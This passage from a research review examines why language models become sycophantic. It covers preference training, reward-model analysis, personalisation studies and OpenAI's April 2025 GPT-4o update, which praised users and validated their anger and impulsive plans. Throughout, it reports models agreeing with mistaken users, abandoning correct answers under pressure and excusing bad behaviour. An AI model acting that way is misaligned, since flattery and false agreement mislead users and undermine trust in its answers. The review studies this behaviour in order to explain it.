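The participants' comments help explain the pattern. Among those whose chatbot both agreed with them and complimented them, 26 were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". One man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone also noticed the agreement, but he credited his own arguments rather than the chatbot's programming: "I think I was making good points". So people can notice agreement and still like it, as long as they can believe they earned it.

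Copied style is harder to explain in such a flattering way, because users are unlikely to think they persuaded the chatbot to write like them. A user who notices it may find it friendly, mocking or strange, and none of these experiments tested which. Brandt and Wang's participants also chatted for only ten minutes, and Sun and Wang's for about six, so they had far fewer chances to notice the copying than someone who talks to the same chatbot every day.

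## How users' preferences reach the model through training

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic made the first substantial case that the ratings used to train language models favour agreement with the user. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a crowdworker preferred a reply, with the other features held equal.

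No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, so training on these ratings pushes a model towards both agreement and accuracy.

The effect of that mixture on a finished model is hard to predict. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the picked replies were less influenced by the user's guesses and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, and during that stage it repeated more of users' mistakes and slanted its feedback further towards what users said they liked.

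The researchers also showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one that convincingly endorsed it and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Their choices of the endorsement are weak evidence for similarity-attraction. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, and the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts for its high score. Those who chose the endorsement probably just found it persuasive.

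### When ratings make a model more agreeable

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training on ratings increases sycophancy. They consider messages in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the model's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. The reward model gives each reply a score, called its reward. After idealised training, the probability of a reply is proportional to

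(original probability) × e^(β × reward)

where β is the optimisation strength. A higher β lets training move the model further from its original behaviour in pursuit of reward.

The rewards come from raters' choices, which are usually converted into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Under this model, if raters pick one reply over another a proportion p of the time, that reply's reward is ln(p / (1 − p)) higher than the other's.

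Suppose, for simplicity, that all agreeing replies earn one reward and all correcting replies earn another. If raters pick the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β).

| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 54% |
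| 1% | 1% | 3% |

Even if users prefer agreement only slightly more than half the time, strong enough optimisation can turn a model that usually corrects people into one that usually agrees with them. The same optimisation has little effect on a model that almost never agreed in the first place. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the effect nearly disappears when the original model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. Training on ratings should therefore increase sycophancy more on questions where the model is unsure of its answer, which probably include most requests for personal advice.

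Replies vary in quality, and so do their rewards. When optimisation is weak, agreement rises if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Agreeing replies can be favoured in most pairings and still have a lower average. For example, if ten agreeing replies are each compared with the same correction, raters might pick nine of them 55% of the time and the tenth only 5% of the time. The tenth reply then lowers the average reward for agreement below the reward for the correction. Strong optimisation can still increase agreement in such cases, because a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh the rest.

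Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

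The reward favoured telling mistaken users they were right on many prompts, although it favoured correcting them on most.

### When raters judge replies to their own messages

Raters might favour replies that agree with the user because they want to see the user supported, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they might favour replies that match their own beliefs, which would reward agreement with the user only when the rater and the user believe the same thing. If the second motive matters much, Shapira and colleagues reason, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They call this the author-coupling conjecture and have not tested it. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes an earlier version from John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who called the choice between having prompt writers or other people rate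 the replies "important and understudied".

Similarity-attraction predicts the same thing, since Byrne's theory gives no reason for a rater to prefer a reply that shares somebody else's opinions. But a rater who simply thinks their own opinion is correct would behave the same way, so confirming the conjecture would not show that liking is the cause.

A better test would have three groups rate the same replies: the people who wrote the prompts, strangers who share the prompt writers' opinions, and strangers who don't. If the like-minded strangers were as biased as the prompt writers, shared opinion would be enough to explain the bias. If the prompt writers were more biased, the likely reason would be that the approval in an agreeing reply is addressed to them.

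### How much raters favour agreement

The preference for agreement looks weak in the largest comparison of real ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade how much replies validated the user's claims and whether each claim deserved validation. They examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset built to study diverse values, with annotators in five countries. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

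| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also involved true claims, where a good reply would agree anyway. Both findings count against the idea that people reward flattery in all cases.

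The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured replies that endorsed invalid moral claims. These voters are real users judging replies to their own messages, so someone who has defended bad behaviour can vote for the reply that excuses it. The gap on Chatbot Arena more than doubled, from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, but in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers played the part of the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

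These results fit the author-coupling conjecture, but they are far from a controlled test of it. The datasets differ in their instructions, their mix of claims and the models that wrote the replies, and HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall. The 23.4 points could reflect a preference for approval as much as for shared opinions.

Even a weak preference for agreement can affect training. Excluding ties, raters picked the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, close to the 55% in the worked example. If raters prefer agreement with true claims, a reward model trained on their choices may learn to reward agreement whether or not the claim is true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the ratings to test it.

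### Agreement that models learn without raters

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied when sycophancy appears in training. A model usually learns to continue text, then imitates example conversations in supervised fine-tuning, and then trains on preferences. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage, for nine comparisons in all. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

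This is the strongest evidence against blaming raters for sycophancy, but it doesn't rule them out as a cause. Many of the example conversations were written by larger models that had gone through preference training, so raters' preferences could have reached the small models indirectly. The three models, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, are also far smaller than the ones most people use.

Some of the agreement was there before supervised fine-tuning. When the models had learned only to continue text, they were given a user's biography and opinions, then a question with two possible answers, and they took the user's side about 72% of the time. They were probably imitating ordinary writing, in which someone who introduces himself as a conservative and then discusses taxes will usually say something conservative. A model that has learned to continue such text will do the same, even if it has never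 been trained on people's preferences. Models may pick up a user's style in the same way.

Backing down under pressure has a different origin from following suggestions. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had learned only to continue text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they leaned further when the suggestion came from a professor rather than a stranger who was usually wrong. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B" made them more likely to answer B. But when a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, these models mostly stuck to it, while the released versions gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly.

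So later training does teach models to give in to users. But in the model families that Yao and colleagues could follow stage by stage, models already gave in after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then increased this tendency in one family and reduced it in another.

Developers can also reward agreement by accident when a language model rates the replies instead of a person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained versions of a small Llama model on the grades. Versions whose grader emphasised one of the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the grader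 favoured its opposite. Values picked at random had mixed effects.

### Personalisation

A model can also come to agree more after training, once it has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

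Jain and colleagues found larger effects with real people. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students, condensed them into memory profiles, and asked five models for advice on quarrels in which the person asking was in the wrong. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with the user. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 did not change significantly. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may have had more effect than the profiles' contents.

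In the same study, two models explained political topics to the students. Their explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. This is the kind of opinion alignment Byrne studied, but it requires only that the model has information about the student's views.

But knowing about the user doesn't always make a model more compliant. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users. The models generally became more emotionally validating. When giving personal advice, they were also more willing to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, they became more open to the user's position, and one model, tested over ten rounds, abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from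 personal experience.

Raters could still play a role in personalisation, since preference training may have taught these models to use a profile to please the user it describes. None of the three papers compares models with and without that training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback apparently making a model sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. ChatGPT began to praise users extravagantly, validate their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

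OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that users' feedback had probably amplified the problem, because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it released the update.

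This episode comes closest to a real-world demonstration that users' liking can make a model more sycophantic through training. The users who pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down were rating replies to their own messages, as in the author-coupling conjecture. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and said only that each "may have played a part". It published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. Lambert also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up. If few people do, the new reward may have reflected the tastes of an unusual minority. Many other users complained as soon as they received the update.

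The episode fits the general idea of feedback better than it fits the two psychological findings. People mostly noticed the flattery, which neither Byrne's work nor Chartrand and Bargh's explains.

The model's standing instructions told it to copy users' style, but OpenAI wrote them itself, so they are no evidence that users' ratings had taught the model to do so. A leaked copy published by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) included the line "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI's quick fix replaced that passage with a request to be direct and avoid flattery, which made the line seem to be a cause of the sycophancy and a link to the chameleon effect. But Willison later added that OpenAI had said the line was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been there for much longer.
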